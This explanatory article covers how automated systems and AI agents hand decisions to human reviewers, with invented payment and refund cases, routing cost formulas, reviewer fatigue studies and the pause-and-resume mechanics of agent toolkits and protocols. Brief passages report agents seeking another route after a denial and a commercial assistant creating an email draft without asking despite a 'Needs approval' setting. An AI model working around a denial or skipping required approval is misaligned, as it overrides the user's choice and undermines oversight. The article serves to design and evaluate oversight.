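# Routing automated AI decisions to human reviewers: interfaces, APIs and the context a reviewer needs

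## What a handoff to a human reviewer consists of

Software now makes many decisions that people used to make, such as whether a card payment goes through, whether a post stays online, and which command to run next on a programmer's computer. Most organisations design it to pass some cases to a person, an arrangement engineers usually call "human in the loop". In a *handoff*, an automated system passes a decision to a person and receives that person's answer. The person, called the *reviewer*, can approve, change or refuse what the system proposes.

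Handoffs have become more pressing with AI agents, programs in which a language model plans a task and carries it out step by step. An agent acts through *tool calls*, requests to run something outside the model, such as a shell command, a payment or an email. One bad call can delete files or move money. The usual protection is an *approval gate*, a point where the program cannot run an action until a reviewer allows it. A gate is easy to add, but how well it protects people depends on which cases reach the reviewer, what the reviewer can see, and what the program does with the answer.

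### Seven parts, followed through one payment

Take an invented case. A woman has bought from an online shop for six years, and the shop expects to earn another $500 from her. One night an order for a $20 gift card comes in on her account, from a phone and a country that are both new, with the card's code going to an unfamiliar email address. The shop's fraud model puts the chance of fraud at 98%, and the software proposes to block the payment. It holds the money and notifies her. A reply comes back from her account: she is travelling and the order is hers. (A thief with her password could have written the same thing.)

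The *trigger* is the rule or score that decides which cases go to a reviewer. The shop's trigger fires when the software proposes a block and a long-standing customer objects. Other triggers use only a score. In the sample data in *Transaction risk prevention*, part of the documentation of the payment processor Stripe, a payment with a risk score of 68 goes to the manual review queue. For AI agents, *A Two-Dimensional Framework for AI Agent Design Patterns* (2026) describes fixed rules that always deny some actions, always allow others and send the rest to a reviewer. The rules sort actions by how much damage they could do and whether anyone could undo them.

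A reviewer can't always tell from a confidence score alone that a case is unlike anything in the model's training data. *Machine Learning with a Reject Option* (Hendrickx, Perini and colleagues, 2021) distinguishes such cases from those where the evidence points both ways. Many common classifiers learn only the boundary between two classes, so their confidence doesn't indicate whether a case is unfamiliar. For example, a fraud model can assign 98% confidence to a pattern that was absent from its training data.

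Next comes the *review request*, the structured message that the reviewer receives. It holds the proposed action, the evidence, the possible answers and the deadline. For the gift card it might look like this:

```json
{
  "request_id": "rev-4107",
  "proposed_action": "block the $20 payment and tell the customer",
  "reason": "fraud model: 98% chance of fraud",
  "evidence": [
    "first order from this phone and this country",
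    "gift card code goes to a new email address",
    "customer for six years, no earlier fraud",
    "customer's reply: travelling, the order is mine"
  ],
  "answers": ["block", "release", "ask_customer"],
  "deadline": "08:00",
  "if_no_answer": "block"
}
```

*Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026) compares the approval prompts of AI agents along six dimensions: what the user approves, at what granularity, what triggers the prompt, which responses the user can give, how much information the prompt includes, and what the designers did to limit fatigue. None of the six covers what happens after the user answers, although that part takes a fair share of the engineering.

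The *queue* holds requests until someone is free, and *assignment* picks the person. PayMongo, another payment processor, lets a shop put the highest risk, the oldest or the highest amount first. Ordering by amount would send a $20 payment to the bottom, even though a customer worth $500 is at stake. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) recommends reviewers who have the expertise to judge the output and nothing to gain from approving it. *Cost-Sensitive Learning to Defer to Multiple Experts with Workload Constraints* (2024) presents a method that estimates what each fraud analyst's typical mistakes cost and uses this to assign alerts within the analysts' capacity. The study used simulated teams of nine synthetic analysts.

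The *reviewer's screen* presents the request in readable form. The list described in Stripe's *Review payments* shows each payment's risk level, customer name, payment method, amount and time. Reviewers can open a detailed page for each payment and use two keys to step from one payment to the next. Designers also choose when to reveal the software's verdict. In *Independent judgment before viewing generative AI recommendations reduces susceptibility to misleading advice*, a randomised experiment, trainee teachers who made up their own minds first were less prone to follow bad advice. It is unknown whether this carries over to a fraud analyst with two minutes per case, but showing the evidence before the verdict is easy to try.

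Then the reviewer gives an *answer*. Stripe lets the reviewer approve the payment, refund it, or refund it and mark it as fraudulent. PayMongo's guide adds the option of asking the customer for proof before deciding. At Stripe, "approve" means that the payment stands, whereas in agent software it normally means that the proposed action goes ahead. When the proposed action is a block, a button marked "Approve" could mean either, so the request above uses "block" and "release" as its answers. According to *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), a study of how software practitioners handle permission decisions, AI agents by design look for another path after a user denies a request. If the reviewer only answers "no" to one command, the agent may try a different command with the same effect.

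*Resumption* is the step in which the software picks up the reviewer's answer and acts on it. Approval does not always trigger the action. Stripe's *Review uncaptured payments* covers payments that have been authorised but not yet collected. Approving the review does not collect the payment, so someone must also press "Capture" or set up an automatic step to do it. Other integrations continue automatically after approval. In Stripe's *Manage fraud and disputes*, a rule flags a payment, Stripe notifies the shop's system, and the order waits under a manual-review status until a click on "Approve" lets the shop proceed with it. Since the wait can last hours, a long-running program usually saves a *checkpoint*, a copy of its state from which the run can continue later, even on another machine. Before acting, the program should also check that the action is still wanted, because the customer may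 have cancelled in the meantime.

The system also has to resume when no reviewer answers in time. The *safe default* is what it does then, such as refusing the action. For the gift card, blocking has a 2% chance of losing a $500 customer, an average loss of $10, and releasing has a 98% chance of losing $20, an average loss of $19.60. The shop therefore blocks the card at the deadline, because the average loss is smaller.

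The last part of a handoff is the *record*, which covers what the software proposed and why, what the screen showed, who answered and when, and the outcome. Flex, a payment service that passes on Stripe's reviews, sends an event when a review opens and lets a shop act on how it closed (approved, refunded, fraudulent or disputed). The record is more likely to show a wrong approval than a wrong block. If a reviewer releases a fraudulent payment, the real cardholder will probably complain and the shop will hear of it, but a genuine customer whose payment stays blocked may shop elsewhere without the shop learning of the mistake.

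### Before the action, after it, or a sample

A review can come before the action, as at an approval gate. Nothing happens until the reviewer answers, so an error the reviewer catches does no harm, but every case in the queue is delayed. With Stripe's uncaptured payments, for example, a reviewer who cancels a payment releases the authorisation, so no refund is needed.

Review after the action suits actions that people can reverse, because the software acts first and a person has to undo its mistakes. A shop can refund a captured payment and stop the parcel, but it cannot recall a gift card whose code a thief has already spent. In the case above, reviewing payments after their release would therefore be too late.

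The third arrangement is review of a sample. A shop whose software passes 10,000 payments a day can ask an analyst to check 300 of them, picked at random. If the analyst finds no errors, the shop can be about 95% confident that the error rate is below 1%. Sampling catches very few of the individual errors, but it lets the shop estimate how often the software goes wrong, including on cases that no trigger would pick out. The shop can also check its reviewers with a *seeded test*, which places a known bad case among real ones to measure whether they catch it.

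Companies mix required approval with review of flagged cases, and shift between them. In TechTarget's *Human-in-the-loop shouldn't rubber-stamp decisions*, Babak Hodjat, chief AI officer of the IT company Cognizant, says that Cognizant's staff must approve transactions that AI agents initiate, using legal, regulatory or ethical criteria. As trust in the agents grows, the company lets them decide more on their own and brings in a person when the system, sometimes through another agent, flags something as out of scope.

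### The owner of the task and the professional reviewer

Some reviewers own the task, such as a programmer who starts a coding agent and then answers its permission prompts. A cardholder who gets a text message asking whether she made a purchase is in a similar position. Owners know the context better than anyone, but they also want the job finished, and each prompt delays it. Participants in *Let the Agent Do It?* said they became less careful over time, clicking through familiar prompts and sometimes skipping review when time was short.

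Many users stop answering approval prompts. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports about agents' handling of files and found that problems with user review contributed to 105 of them. In 80, approval was automatic, for instance because the user had switched on a mode that allows every action without asking. Users who leave that mode off can face hundreds of prompts in a session. In 31, the prompt gave the user too little information to judge the action, typically because it showed a command but not its effect on the files, so a prompt to run a setup script would look routine whatever the script contained.

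Professional reviewers, such as fraud analysts, review cases as their job and can stay independent of whoever profits from an approval. They lack context, so the review request has to include it. They also often lack authority. Dan Leiva, founder of the advisory firm CXAmplify, told TechTarget that reviewers must be able to say something is wrong without being penalized, because otherwise nobody will. Paying analysts by cases closed per hour unintentionally creates such a penalty.

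### Which cases are worth sending

Reviews cost money and reviewers make mistakes, so an organization should send a case to a reviewer only when the expected gain is larger than the cost of the review plus the expected loss from reviewer mistakes. Let p be the probability that the system is wrong, L the loss if it is, d the share of errors the reviewer catches, c the cost of a review, f the share of correct decisions the reviewer overturns, and M the cost of overturning one.

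Without a review the expected loss is p·L. With one, the shop pays c for certain, still loses p·L·(1 − d) on errors that the reviewer misses, and loses (1 − p)·f·M on right decisions that the reviewer spoils. Subtracting one from the other gives the rule. Send the case when

p·L·d > c + (1 − p)·f·M

In the language of testing, 1 − d is the reviewer's *miss rate* and f is the reviewer's *false-alarm rate*.

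For the gift card, p is 2% and L is $500, the profit the shop loses if it drives a good customer away. M is $20, the value the shop loses if a reviewer releases the card to a thief. If a review costs $4 in wages, supervision and software, and reviewers overturn 2% of correct decisions, the right-hand side is $4 plus 0.98 × 0.02 × $20, or $4.39. A reviewer who catches 80% of wrong blocks gains the shop 0.02 × $500 × 0.8 = $8, so the shop should send the case. With a reviewer who catches 30%, the gain falls to $3 and the shop should let the block stand. The break-even catch rate is about 44%.

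The rule comes from work on machines that read printed characters. Chow (1957) treated recognition as a problem of statistical risk, with separate weights for errors, rejections and correct readings. Chow's *On optimum recognition error and reject tradeoff* (1970) described an optimum rule for rejecting doubtful cases and the general relation between error and rejection rates. *Regression with Cost-based Rejection* (2023) gives the rule in its modern form. An error has a loss of 1, a rejection has a loss of c, and the machine should hand the case over when the probability of its best guess is no more than 1 − c. Apart from ties, the longer rule reduces to this one if L is 1 and the reviewer is perfect (d = 1 and f = 0). Hendrickx and colleagues note that in a choice between two classes, c must also stay below 0.5, since a random guess would otherwise have a lower expected loss than a rejection.

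Reviewer errors raise the threshold considerably. A perfect reviewer at $4 would justify sending every such payment with p above 0.8%. At f = 2%, the threshold rises to 1.1% when d = 0.8 and to 2.9% when d = 0.3.

Chow's rule assumes that p is the true probability, and Hendrickx and colleagues warn that it is not appropriate when the scores are estimated from data, as they nearly always are in practice. If the fraud model's 2% is really 1%, the gain at d = 0.8 drops to $4, which is less than the $4.40 cost, so the handoff is no longer worthwhile. One remedy is to set the threshold from measured error rates instead of the model's confidence. A cruder one is to rank the cases by confidence and hand over a fixed share, such as the least certain 5%, which only requires the ranking to be right.

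### Why reviewers miss errors

Two failures lower d. *Overreliance*, also called automation bias, means accepting an automated output when the available evidence shows it to be wrong. *Show me the evidence* (2026) leaves out the condition about evidence, defining overreliance as accepting AI output when it is incorrect, and also counts handing the AI decisions it should not make. The condition is worth keeping because it excludes errors caused by an incomplete request. If the gift card request had left out the six years of custom and the customer's reply, a reviewer who upheld a wrong block would have had no evidence that it was wrong. *Measuring and mitigating overreliance to build human-compatible AI* (2025) finds that definitions across disciplines agree that overreliance is mostly unintentional and comes from a mismatch between what people expect of a system and what it can do.

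How common automation bias is depends on who is reviewing what. *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) counted nine studies that found automation bias and four that did not, though its breakdown of the nine adds up to ten, so the tally is approximate. Five of the studies that found bias used online crowd workers on tasks in which they had no stake, such as predicting whether a criminal would reoffend. The evidence for bias was much weaker when domain experts did something close to their real work, and all four studies that did not find it were of this kind. The survey suggests that much of the measured bias comes from participants who had no reason to check.

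However, expertise does not guarantee that a reviewer will catch the AI's mistakes. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in clinical reasoning, describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists rated 50 mammograms with suggestions they believed came from a new AI product. The suggestions were right for the first ten mammograms and wrong for 12 of the next 40. When the suggestion was wrong, the share of correct ratings fell from 79.7% to 19.8% among inexperienced readers and from 82.3% to 45.5% among very experienced ones. The AI was simulated and wrong far more often than a usable product would be, so the sizes of these drops do not transfer to a clinic. But the results show that confident suggestions can lead people into errors even in their own job. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) attributes the variation to task, interface and accountability,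 and a handoff designer has some influence over the last two.

*Approval fatigue* is the loss of attention that follows many review requests, most of them harmless. Overreliance, by contrast, can occur on the first case of the day. *Habituation at the Gate* (2026) tracked people who review code written by AI agents. Among reviewers whose approval rate changed by at least five percentage points, 65% came to approve more often and 35% less often. Among 241 reviewers of code from the agent Copilot, the approval rate rose by 9.1 points. Rising approval could also mean that the code got better or that reviewers learned when to trust it. The paper's analysis of how much effort went into comments favours habituation, but without a count of missed defects, the effect on d remains unknown.

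If a reviewer's attention runs down with use, each request makes them a little worse at the next one, an effect the routing rule may not account for. In *Oversight Has a Capacity*, Turan (2026) argues that a coding agent that sends its reviewer five hundred actions a day can be less safe than one that sends five. Turan simulated a reviewer who is perfectly reliable up to a set capacity, then loses two percentage points of reliability with each further request, down to a floor of 20%. With a capacity of 25 and a test set of 125 hand-labelled agent actions, the best policy sent 64% of the actions to the reviewer and let 42% of the dangerous ones through, compared with 57% when every action was sent.

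Turan says that the result follows from the assumed curve. Nobody has yet fitted that curve to real reviewers of agent actions. With that simulated reviewer in the shop, d drops below the gift card's break-even of 44% at the 54th request of the shift. *Fatigue-Aware Learning to Defer via Constrained Optimisation* (2026) includes such a decline in its routing, so the choice between machine and person takes account of how much work the person has already done.

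Turan excludes fields where the correct answer becomes known later, such as bank fraud, arguing that one can measure how well the person and the machine each perform there and use the better one. This is fair for payments that go through but doubtful for blocked ones, because the shop rarely learns which blocks were wrong. To find out, it would have to let through a small random share of the payments it would otherwise block.

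### How many reviewers

Suppose the shop's triggers produce 600 requests an hour and each takes two minutes to review. That is 1,200 minutes of work, which would keep 20 reviewers fully busy. Because requests come in bursts, 20 is too few in practice. A team of 24 can review 720 requests an hour, which leaves some slack.

If a sale or a wave of fraud raises the load to 900 requests an hour, the backlog grows by 180 every hour. After one hour, a new request waits 15 minutes. After four hours, the backlog is 720 and the wait is an hour. If requests expire after an hour, the system from then on applies the safe default to one in five without a reviewer seeing them.

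The shop can bring in more people (30 would be fully busy at this load), raise the trigger's threshold, or let the reviewers hurry. If they hurry, each of the 24 reviewers would have 96 seconds per case instead of 120 to clear 900 requests an hour. Managers may prefer this because it doesn't appear in the budget, but the time saved probably comes from d.

Reviewers can also cost more than the computing they supervise. McKinsey's *Where AI agents pay off* (2026) puts human oversight at 70 to 75% of the variable running costs of an AI agent that handles customer service for a bank, against 20 to 25% for tokens, the units of text by which model companies charge. For the onboarding of new bank customers, it expects risk and functional experts to review 10 to 20% of the runs. McKinsey shows no data behind these shares, so they are best treated as estimates. It advises redesigning the work so that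 fewer exceptions arise and each review is simpler. In the gift card example, a request clear enough to halve the cost of a review to $2 would lower the break-even catch rate from 44% to 24%, provided that the reviewer still reads the evidence.

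## How agent software pauses for approval and resumes

When an AI agent reaches an approval gate, its plan, the results it has collected and the action it proposes are all in the computer's memory. A restart during the wait would erase them, so agent software saves a checkpoint at the gate, ends the run, and resumes from the checkpoint when the reviewer answers.

Earlier services for human review could skip most of this because they didn't have to resume a half-finished job, as an agent does after stopping before a payment. Amazon's cloud business launched Augmented AI in December 2019 to send uncertain machine-learning predictions to people. It had built-in connections to Textract, which reads text and form fields from scanned documents, and Rekognition, which flags images that a website may want to block. Customers set a confidence threshold for review, so that, for example, any invoice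 field Textract read with less than 90% confidence went to a person. They could also add a random sample of the rest. Reviewers saw each case on a web page built from a template. They could be the customer's own staff, a vendor's staff, or workers on Mechanical Turk, Amazon's marketplace for small online tasks. The service saved the answer as a file in the customer's cloud storage, and the customer's own program had to decide what to do with it.

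### Ending a run and starting it again

In LangGraph, a programming library from LangChain, a developer writes an agent as a set of steps, or nodes, and can place an *interrupt* in any of them. When the program reaches the interrupt, LangGraph stops the run, saves a checkpoint under a label (the thread ID), and passes the question for the reviewer to the application that started the run. The run can stay paused indefinitely. Once the reviewer answers, the application starts LangGraph again with the same thread ID and the answer, which the program receives as the result of the interrupt. With a new thread ID, LangGraph would start an empty run instead. A developer can keep checkpoints in memory during tests, but a restart clears memory, so a production system needs to store them in a database.

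LangChain also has a ready-made gate that checks each tool call against a policy before the tool runs. The policy lists the tools that need review and the answers a reviewer may give for each. "Approve" runs the call as proposed, and "edit" runs it with changed arguments. "Reject" blocks the call and sends the reviewer's feedback to the model. "Respond" puts the reviewer's text in place of the tool's result, which suits tools whose only purpose is to ask a person a question. It is a bad way to refuse a payment, because the model treats the text as the output of a successful call. If a reviewer types "no, too much" as a response, the agent could tell the customer that the money is on its way.

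The policy can also contain a condition, so that only some calls to a tool pause. LangGraph checks the condition again when the run resumes, and if it no longer holds, the tool runs regardless of the reviewer's answer. For example, if refunds pause only outside office hours, a refund proposed at 20:00 and rejected at 09:40 the next morning still goes out, because the office is open when the run resumes. The condition should therefore depend only on things that stay the same during the wait, such as the refund amount.

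In LangGraph, an interrupt works by raising an exception, which programs normally use to signal errors. Code that catches every exception and carries on will also catch the interrupt, so the application never gets the request for review. A developer who adds such code to make an agent more robust may disable its approval step without noticing.

OpenAI's *Human-in-the-loop* describes how the company's Agents SDK, a toolkit for building agents, pauses for approval. A developer marks a tool as needing approval, either always or only under a certain condition. When the model calls the tool, the SDK holds the call back, ends the turn, and returns a list of interruptions and a RunState object that contains the state of the run. The application can save this object as text in a database and shut down. Later it rebuilds the object, marks each interruption as approved or rejected, and resumes the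 agent from where it stopped.

An agent can also use another agent as a tool. If a customer-service agent consults a refund agent, and the refund agent calls the payment tool, the request for approval appears in the outer agent's list, so the application has only one list to watch. The developer can gate both layers. Permission to consult the refund agent then doesn't cover the payment that the refund agent goes on to propose. (OpenAI's documentation uses "handoff" for work that passes from one agent to another, with no person involved.)

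*Human-in-the-loop patterns*, from the cloud hosting company Cloudflare, describes workflows that can pause for approval for months or longer without keeping an agent running. Cloudflare has a separate mechanism for agents that write code to call their tools. When the code reaches a tool that needs approval, the platform records the call and its arguments and stops the code. After approval, the platform runs the same code again from the top, filling in the logged results of calls that had already finished, so only the approved call and whatever follows it actually run.

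### A refund of $1,840

Take an invented furniture shop whose customer-service agent needs approval for any refund above $500. On Monday at 16:10 a customer writes that all four dining chairs in order 5521 have cracked legs, and attaches photographs. The chairs cost $460 each, so the agent proposes a refund of $1,840. The gate stops the run and sends this review request:

```json
{
  "request_id": "rr-301",
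  "thread_id": "support-5521",
  "tool": "refund_payment",
  "arguments": {"order": "5521", "amount_cents": 184000},
  "order_version": 7,
  "policy": "full refund for items damaged in delivery",
  "evidence": ["4 chairs at $460", "customer's message", "6 photographs"],
  "effect": "order 5521: amount kept falls from $1,840 to $0",
  "answers": ["approve", "edit", "reject"],
  "reviewers": "refunds-team",
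  "deadline": "Tuesday 16:10",
  "if_no_answer": "reject",
  "idempotency_key": "refund-rr-301"
}
```

| Field | Purpose |
|---|---|
| request_id | Connects an answer to this proposal when several are pending |
| thread_id | Identifies the checkpoint that the software has to load |
| tool, arguments | State exactly what will run; whole cents avoid rounding errors |
| order_version | A number that the shop's database raises at every change to the order, so the software can detect changes during the wait |
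| policy | Gives the reviewer the rule to apply |
| evidence | Lets the reviewer check the agent's claim |
| effect | Shows what will be different afterwards |
| answers | Tells the application which buttons to offer |
| reviewers | Limits who may answer |
| deadline, if_no_answer | Set the length of the wait and the safe default |
| idempotency_key | Prevents a second payment if the software repeats the step |

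*BLINDSPOT* (2026), a benchmark that tests how safely agents with tools behave over long tasks, offers a fuller model of the evidence to give a reviewer. When its automated judges disagree, or their confidence falls below a threshold, a person decides. The reviewer sees the user's goal, the relevant policy rule, and the disputed part of the run with its tool calls and results. The reviewer also sees the state of the system before and after the disputed actions, the difference between the two, and the reason the judges disagreed. Review in *BLINDSPOT* happens after the run, so the final state is already known. An approval gate has to predict that state before the action runs, as the "effect" line in the refund request does.

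At 02:00 on Tuesday the shop's server restarts to install an update. The checkpoint survives because it is in a database. At 09:40 a reviewer opens the request, sees in the photographs that one chair is undamaged, and lowers the amount to $1,380, the price of three chairs. But at 18:00 on Monday a warehouse worker had already sent the customer a free replacement for one of the damaged chairs, so the shop now owes only $920. If the software carries out the reviewer's answer as given, it overpays by $460.

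The *Collaborative Human-Agent Protocol (CHAP)* (2026), a proposed standard for work that people and agents share, would keep the reviewer's edit as structured data, with the old amount, the new amount, the reason and some tags. With a few hundred such records, the shop could see how often reviewers lower a refund and whether the agent tends to overlook undamaged items in photographs. If reviewers instead rejected the refund and typed a comment, the shop would have much less data to count.

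### What can go wrong during the wait

When LangGraph resumes, it restarts the interrupted node from its first line, so any code before the interrupt runs again. If the node emails the customer that the shop is looking into the refund and then pauses, the customer gets the same email again when the node resumes. LangChain advises developers to put such actions after the interrupt or in a separate node.

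The repetition is more dangerous if the node calls the language model before it pauses. The model can produce a different answer when the node resumes, so it may propose another amount, and the approval would then apply to a refund the reviewer never saw. In the forum thread *Pre-interrupt() code re-runs on resume*, a developer describes nodes in which the code before the pause should run only once, so that a person can verify the work. The developer had found an internal marker that shows whether a node is resuming, but LangGraph also sets it when it retries a failed node. The dependable remedy is to split the node in two. The first node produces the proposal, which LangGraph saves, and the second asks the reviewer about the saved version. The developer fairly calls this "ceremony", but without it the executed text can differ from the approved text.

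A program can still pay twice even if the payment comes after the interrupt. If the server crashes after the payment processor has sent the money but before LangGraph has saved that fact, a retry sends it again. An *idempotency key* prevents this. The program attaches this label to the payment, and a processor that supports such keys returns the first result when it receives the same label again. The program has to create the key once and save it in the checkpoint, because a new key for each attempt gives no protection. Processors may discard old keys, so a run that resumes after a long wait should also check whether the order already has this refund.

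The changed order needs a different check. LangChain recommends reading prices, stock and policy again after a long interrupt. The shop's software compares the version number in the request, 7, with the current one, 8. They differ, so it does not pay the $1,380. It sends a new request that mentions the replacement chair, and the reviewer approves $920 at 09:55.

If the shop compares version numbers, a customer who corrects a phone number voids the approval, because the correction also raises the version. The shop could instead compare only the details that the refund depends on, such as the items, the replacements sent and the earlier refunds. That would spare reviewers some needless requests, but if a developer leaves a detail off the list, the software will miss changes to it and accept stale approvals. Either way, the software should check the order and reserve the money in a single database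 operation, so that nobody can change the order between the two steps.

An approval must also cover only the action the reviewer saw. The software can enforce this by computing a digest of the action's arguments, a short code that changes whenever any of them changes. It stores the digest with the reviewer's answer and computes it again just before the payment. If the amount or the order number has changed, the digests don't match and the software stops the payment. If the reviewer edits the arguments, the software stores the digest of the edited version.

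Some convenient options let one approval cover several actions. OpenAI's SDK lets the application mark a tool as approved for the rest of the run, and saves that choice with the run. A reviewer who selects this option for a $20 refund also approves any later refund in that run, even one for $1,840. When an agent operates a computer's screen, one approval can also cover a batch of actions, such as moving the pointer and then clicking, so the request has to list them all.

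Edits can also cause repeated calls. LangChain warns that large changes to a call may lead the model to reconsider its approach and run the tool again. If the shop's agent proposes a $1,840 refund and a reviewer changes it to $920, the agent may treat the remaining $920 as still owed and propose a second refund. By default, LangChain's newer per-call mode (described below) puts a note before the result that a reviewer replaced the call. The shop can also make the refund tool refuse any payment that would take the order's refunds above what the order allows. This limit doesn't depend on how the model interprets the note.

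If the agent also proposes a $75 voucher while the refund is waiting, LangChain's default mode lists both actions in a single pause, and the application has to return the reviewer's answers in the same order. If the application sorts the list by amount for the reviewer and returns the answers in that order, it could pay the refund that the reviewer rejected. In per-call mode, which LangChain recommends for new agents, each pending action has its own ID, and each answer refers to that ID.

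Even with IDs, a tool can run twice. If an application sends several answers together and one is invalid, the tools for the valid ones may run while their requests still show as pending. A reviewer who answers those requests again runs the tools a second time. The application can avoid this by checking every answer before sending any, or by sending them one at a time. In OpenAI's toolkit, the application can also answer only some of the requests. The answered calls can continue, and the run pauses again for the rest.

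An agent often acts with an access token, a temporary password that may last only an hour, so the token may expire before the reviewer answers. The software should save a reference to the account and request a new token when it resumes. This keeps the token out of the database and lets the shop confirm that the agent is still allowed to make refunds. OpenAI warns that the saved state includes whatever data the application gave the run, so developers should keep secrets out of that data unless they mean to store them.

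If the software is updated while a run waits for approval, the saved run may resume on different code from the code it started with. LangGraph matches answers to the interrupts within a node by their order, so if an update adds a question before the one the reviewer was asked, the reviewer's answer goes to the new question. For long approvals, OpenAI recommends storing a version number with the saved state and keeping the old version of the toolkit installed beside the new one, so that each paused run finishes on the version it started with.

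If the reviewer never answers, LangGraph waits indefinitely, so the developer has to set a time limit. Cloudflare's example has a reminder after four hours and escalation to a manager after 24, but it only writes both to the program's log. After seven days the workflow stops with an error. A developer who copies the code still has to write the messages and a safe default for when no one answers. For the refund, rejecting at the deadline is safer, because the shop can pay later but may not be able to recover a wrong payment. The shop should tell the customer that the request is still open and give the case to another reviewer.

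*Collaborative Human-Agent Protocol (CHAP)* requires software to distinguish a reviewer who declares that they should not decide a case from a timeout or a failure. The shop should reassign the request at once when a reviewer abstains, while a reminder may be enough when nobody has opened it. When the deadline passes, the software should close the request in the same operation that applies the safe default, so that a late click on "approve" has no effect.

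### Requests that pass between programs

The person who has to answer a question may be using a different program from the one that needs the answer. The Model Context Protocol (MCP) is an open standard that lets AI applications use tools provided by other programs, called servers. A server can ask the user a question through *elicitation*, in which the application shows the question and the user can accept, decline or dismiss it. Under MCP, servers must not use a form to ask for passwords or payment credentials and must send the user to a web page instead. The application should also make clear which server is asking, because a user may trust a payment system but not a recently installed calendar tool.

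Until July 2026, a server could send its question in the middle of a call, and the call stayed active while the application responded (Körbächer, 2026, *Designing requestState for Multi Round-Trip Requests*). The current method, set out in Model Context Protocol's *Multi Round-Trip Requests*, ends the call instead. If the shop's agent calls a refund tool that needs confirmation, the server returns a list of questions and a piece of text, the request state, that contains whatever the server needs to remember. The application collects the answer, then sends the original call again with the answer and the unchanged text. The server stores nothing between the two calls, so it can restart safely and any copy of it can handle the second call.

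The request state travels through the user's application, where an attacker could alter it. If it affects what the server allows, the server must protect it with a cryptographic code and reject any copy that fails the check. Model Context Protocol also recommends including the logged-in person's identity, a short expiry time, and a digest of the request's main parameters. An attacker then can't use another person's approval, or use an approval for $920 to obtain $9,200. The same person could still send an approval twice before it expires, so the server has to keep its own list of used approvals.

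A request that expires quickly does not work for a reviewer who answers the next morning. Cloudflare gives the typical wait as minutes for an MCP question and months or years for a workflow approval. A refund that waits overnight for approval therefore needs a saved checkpoint, though MCP could still be used to ask a final question of someone at the keyboard.

The Agent Client Protocol, which connects code editors to coding agents, has the same three answers as MCP, and agents must treat any answer they do not recognise as a dismissal. The Agent2Agent protocol, which Google introduced in 2025 so that agents from different companies can give one another tasks, uses a task status instead. The status changes to "input-required" when the task needs more information and "auth-required" when it needs a login. The agent that assigned the task then sends another message with the same task ID, and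 the work continues.

These signals don't guarantee that a person answers. In Agent2Agent, the agent that assigned the task may reply itself, and in MCP, the application may get the information from the user or from other sources. If the shop needs a person's decision, it has to verify who answered.

### Proof of who approved what

Cloudflare's sample code doesn't verify who approved an action. The "Approve" button in the browser sends the name "admin" to the server, which records whatever name it receives. The example for sensitive actions that need several approvers rejects a second approval under the same user ID, but the caller supplies the ID, so one person could approve twice under different IDs. Sample code often leaves out the login to stay short. In a real system, the server should take the reviewer's identity from their login session and check that they may approve refunds of this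 size.

Cloudflare's sample also keeps an audit table of approvals, which records the workflow, the decision, the reviewer's name, the time and an optional reason. The table has no column for the amount, so it could not prove whether the reviewer agreed to $1,840 or $920. It accepts only "approved" and "rejected" as decisions, so it can't record an edit or a timeout. Nothing in the sample prevents later changes to the table, although the comments describe the log as immutable. The shop could give the program permission to add rows but not alter them, and keep a copy in a separate system.

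Zhao and Wei (2026), in *From Matching Models to Recruiting Agents*, propose a much fuller record. Their review covers AI in recruitment, where the reviewer might be a recruiter deciding whether a candidate gets an interview. They describe the handoff as a contract with five parts. First, a case goes to a person because of uncertainty, missing or conflicting evidence, sensitive information, a policy exception or an irreversible action. Second, the reviewer sees the evidence and the exact action proposed. Third, the reviewer is competent to decide and has the power to ask for more information, override or stop the process. Fourth, the software treats a recommendation and its execution as separate steps, each with its own permission. Fifth, it records the reason for any override and gives people a way to challenge the result where the law requires one.

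For audits, the software would save each handoff as a versioned record. The record identifies the case and the request, and shows how the system determined which person the candidate's data belongs to. It covers the source of the candidate pool, the filters applied, the claims about each hiring criterion with their sources, and the uncertainty. It also includes the proposed action, the authority that action needs, the reviewer's decision and reason, the times, and the recovery state. Zhao and Wei note that such a record lets an auditor test the contract without assuming that the approval screen accurately showed the underlying trace.

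Most of this applies to the refund. The record would keep both requests, along with the reviewer's edit to $1,380, the failed check on the order and the final approval of $920. The recovery state would show whether the payment went out, failed or still needs a retry, which matters if the server crashes at 09:56. The record should also include the model and prompt versions, which the paper lists among the reviewer's evidence, because the shop may have changed either by the time somebody investigates.

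Zhao and Wei present the contract as a future direction and have not tested it. They suggest comparing it with ordinary review under a fixed budget of reviewers' time, and measuring the quality of decisions and corrections, delay, automation bias and the number of appeals. The time budget makes the test hard, because a reviewer who has to read the sources for every criterion handles fewer cases, and the fuller evidence has to raise the share of errors caught enough to compensate. The closest working example they cite is a system at the UK Department for Education, which runs 11 automated checks on apprenticeship vacancies and passes a case to a person when a check fails to run properly. That account comes from the department and describes the system before its deployment.

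### What users are asked and what the software enforces

A complete record and a correct checkpoint help only if the gate stops the actions the user thinks it stops. In *How Agents Ask for Permission*, Michael and Roesner (2026) surveyed 21 proposed permission systems, then tested five commercial agents in late May and early June 2026, checking which permissions a user could set and whether each agent kept to them.

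Anthropic's Claude chatbot offered three settings for each permission: "Always allow", "Blocked" and "Needs approval". Under "Needs approval", Claude created an email draft without asking, and the browser's log showed that the request had been marked as not requiring approval. When the researchers asked why, Claude replied that it had inferred permission from their prompt. They conclude that an AI reviewer sometimes answers in the user's place without notice, and they found no way to turn this off except by removing access to the tool. A draft is harmless compared with a sent email, and a model's account of its own behaviour is weak evidence of how the product works. The log is better evidence, and it shows behaviour that contradicts the setting's label.

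ChatGPT's approval requirements depended on the mode. Chat mode asked for approval of every action that a permission covered, and users could not approve actions in advance. Agent mode, which controls a browser on a remote computer, had no permission settings for that browser. It opened Gmail without asking, although chat mode needed permission to do so. Users accustomed to chat mode's requests would have had no reason to expect agent mode to skip them.

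Withdrawing a permission was sometimes as hard as setting one. In Claude Cowork, Anthropic's agent for desktop work, users could not revoke access to a folder once they had granted it. New sessions started without that access, but an old session kept it, even when someone reopened the session from the history. As in the refund example, a stale approval carried over with no check on resumption. Control was clearer in OpenAI's coding agent Codex, where the automatic reviewer was off by default and the user could switch it off at any time, though when on it applied to every tool in the session.

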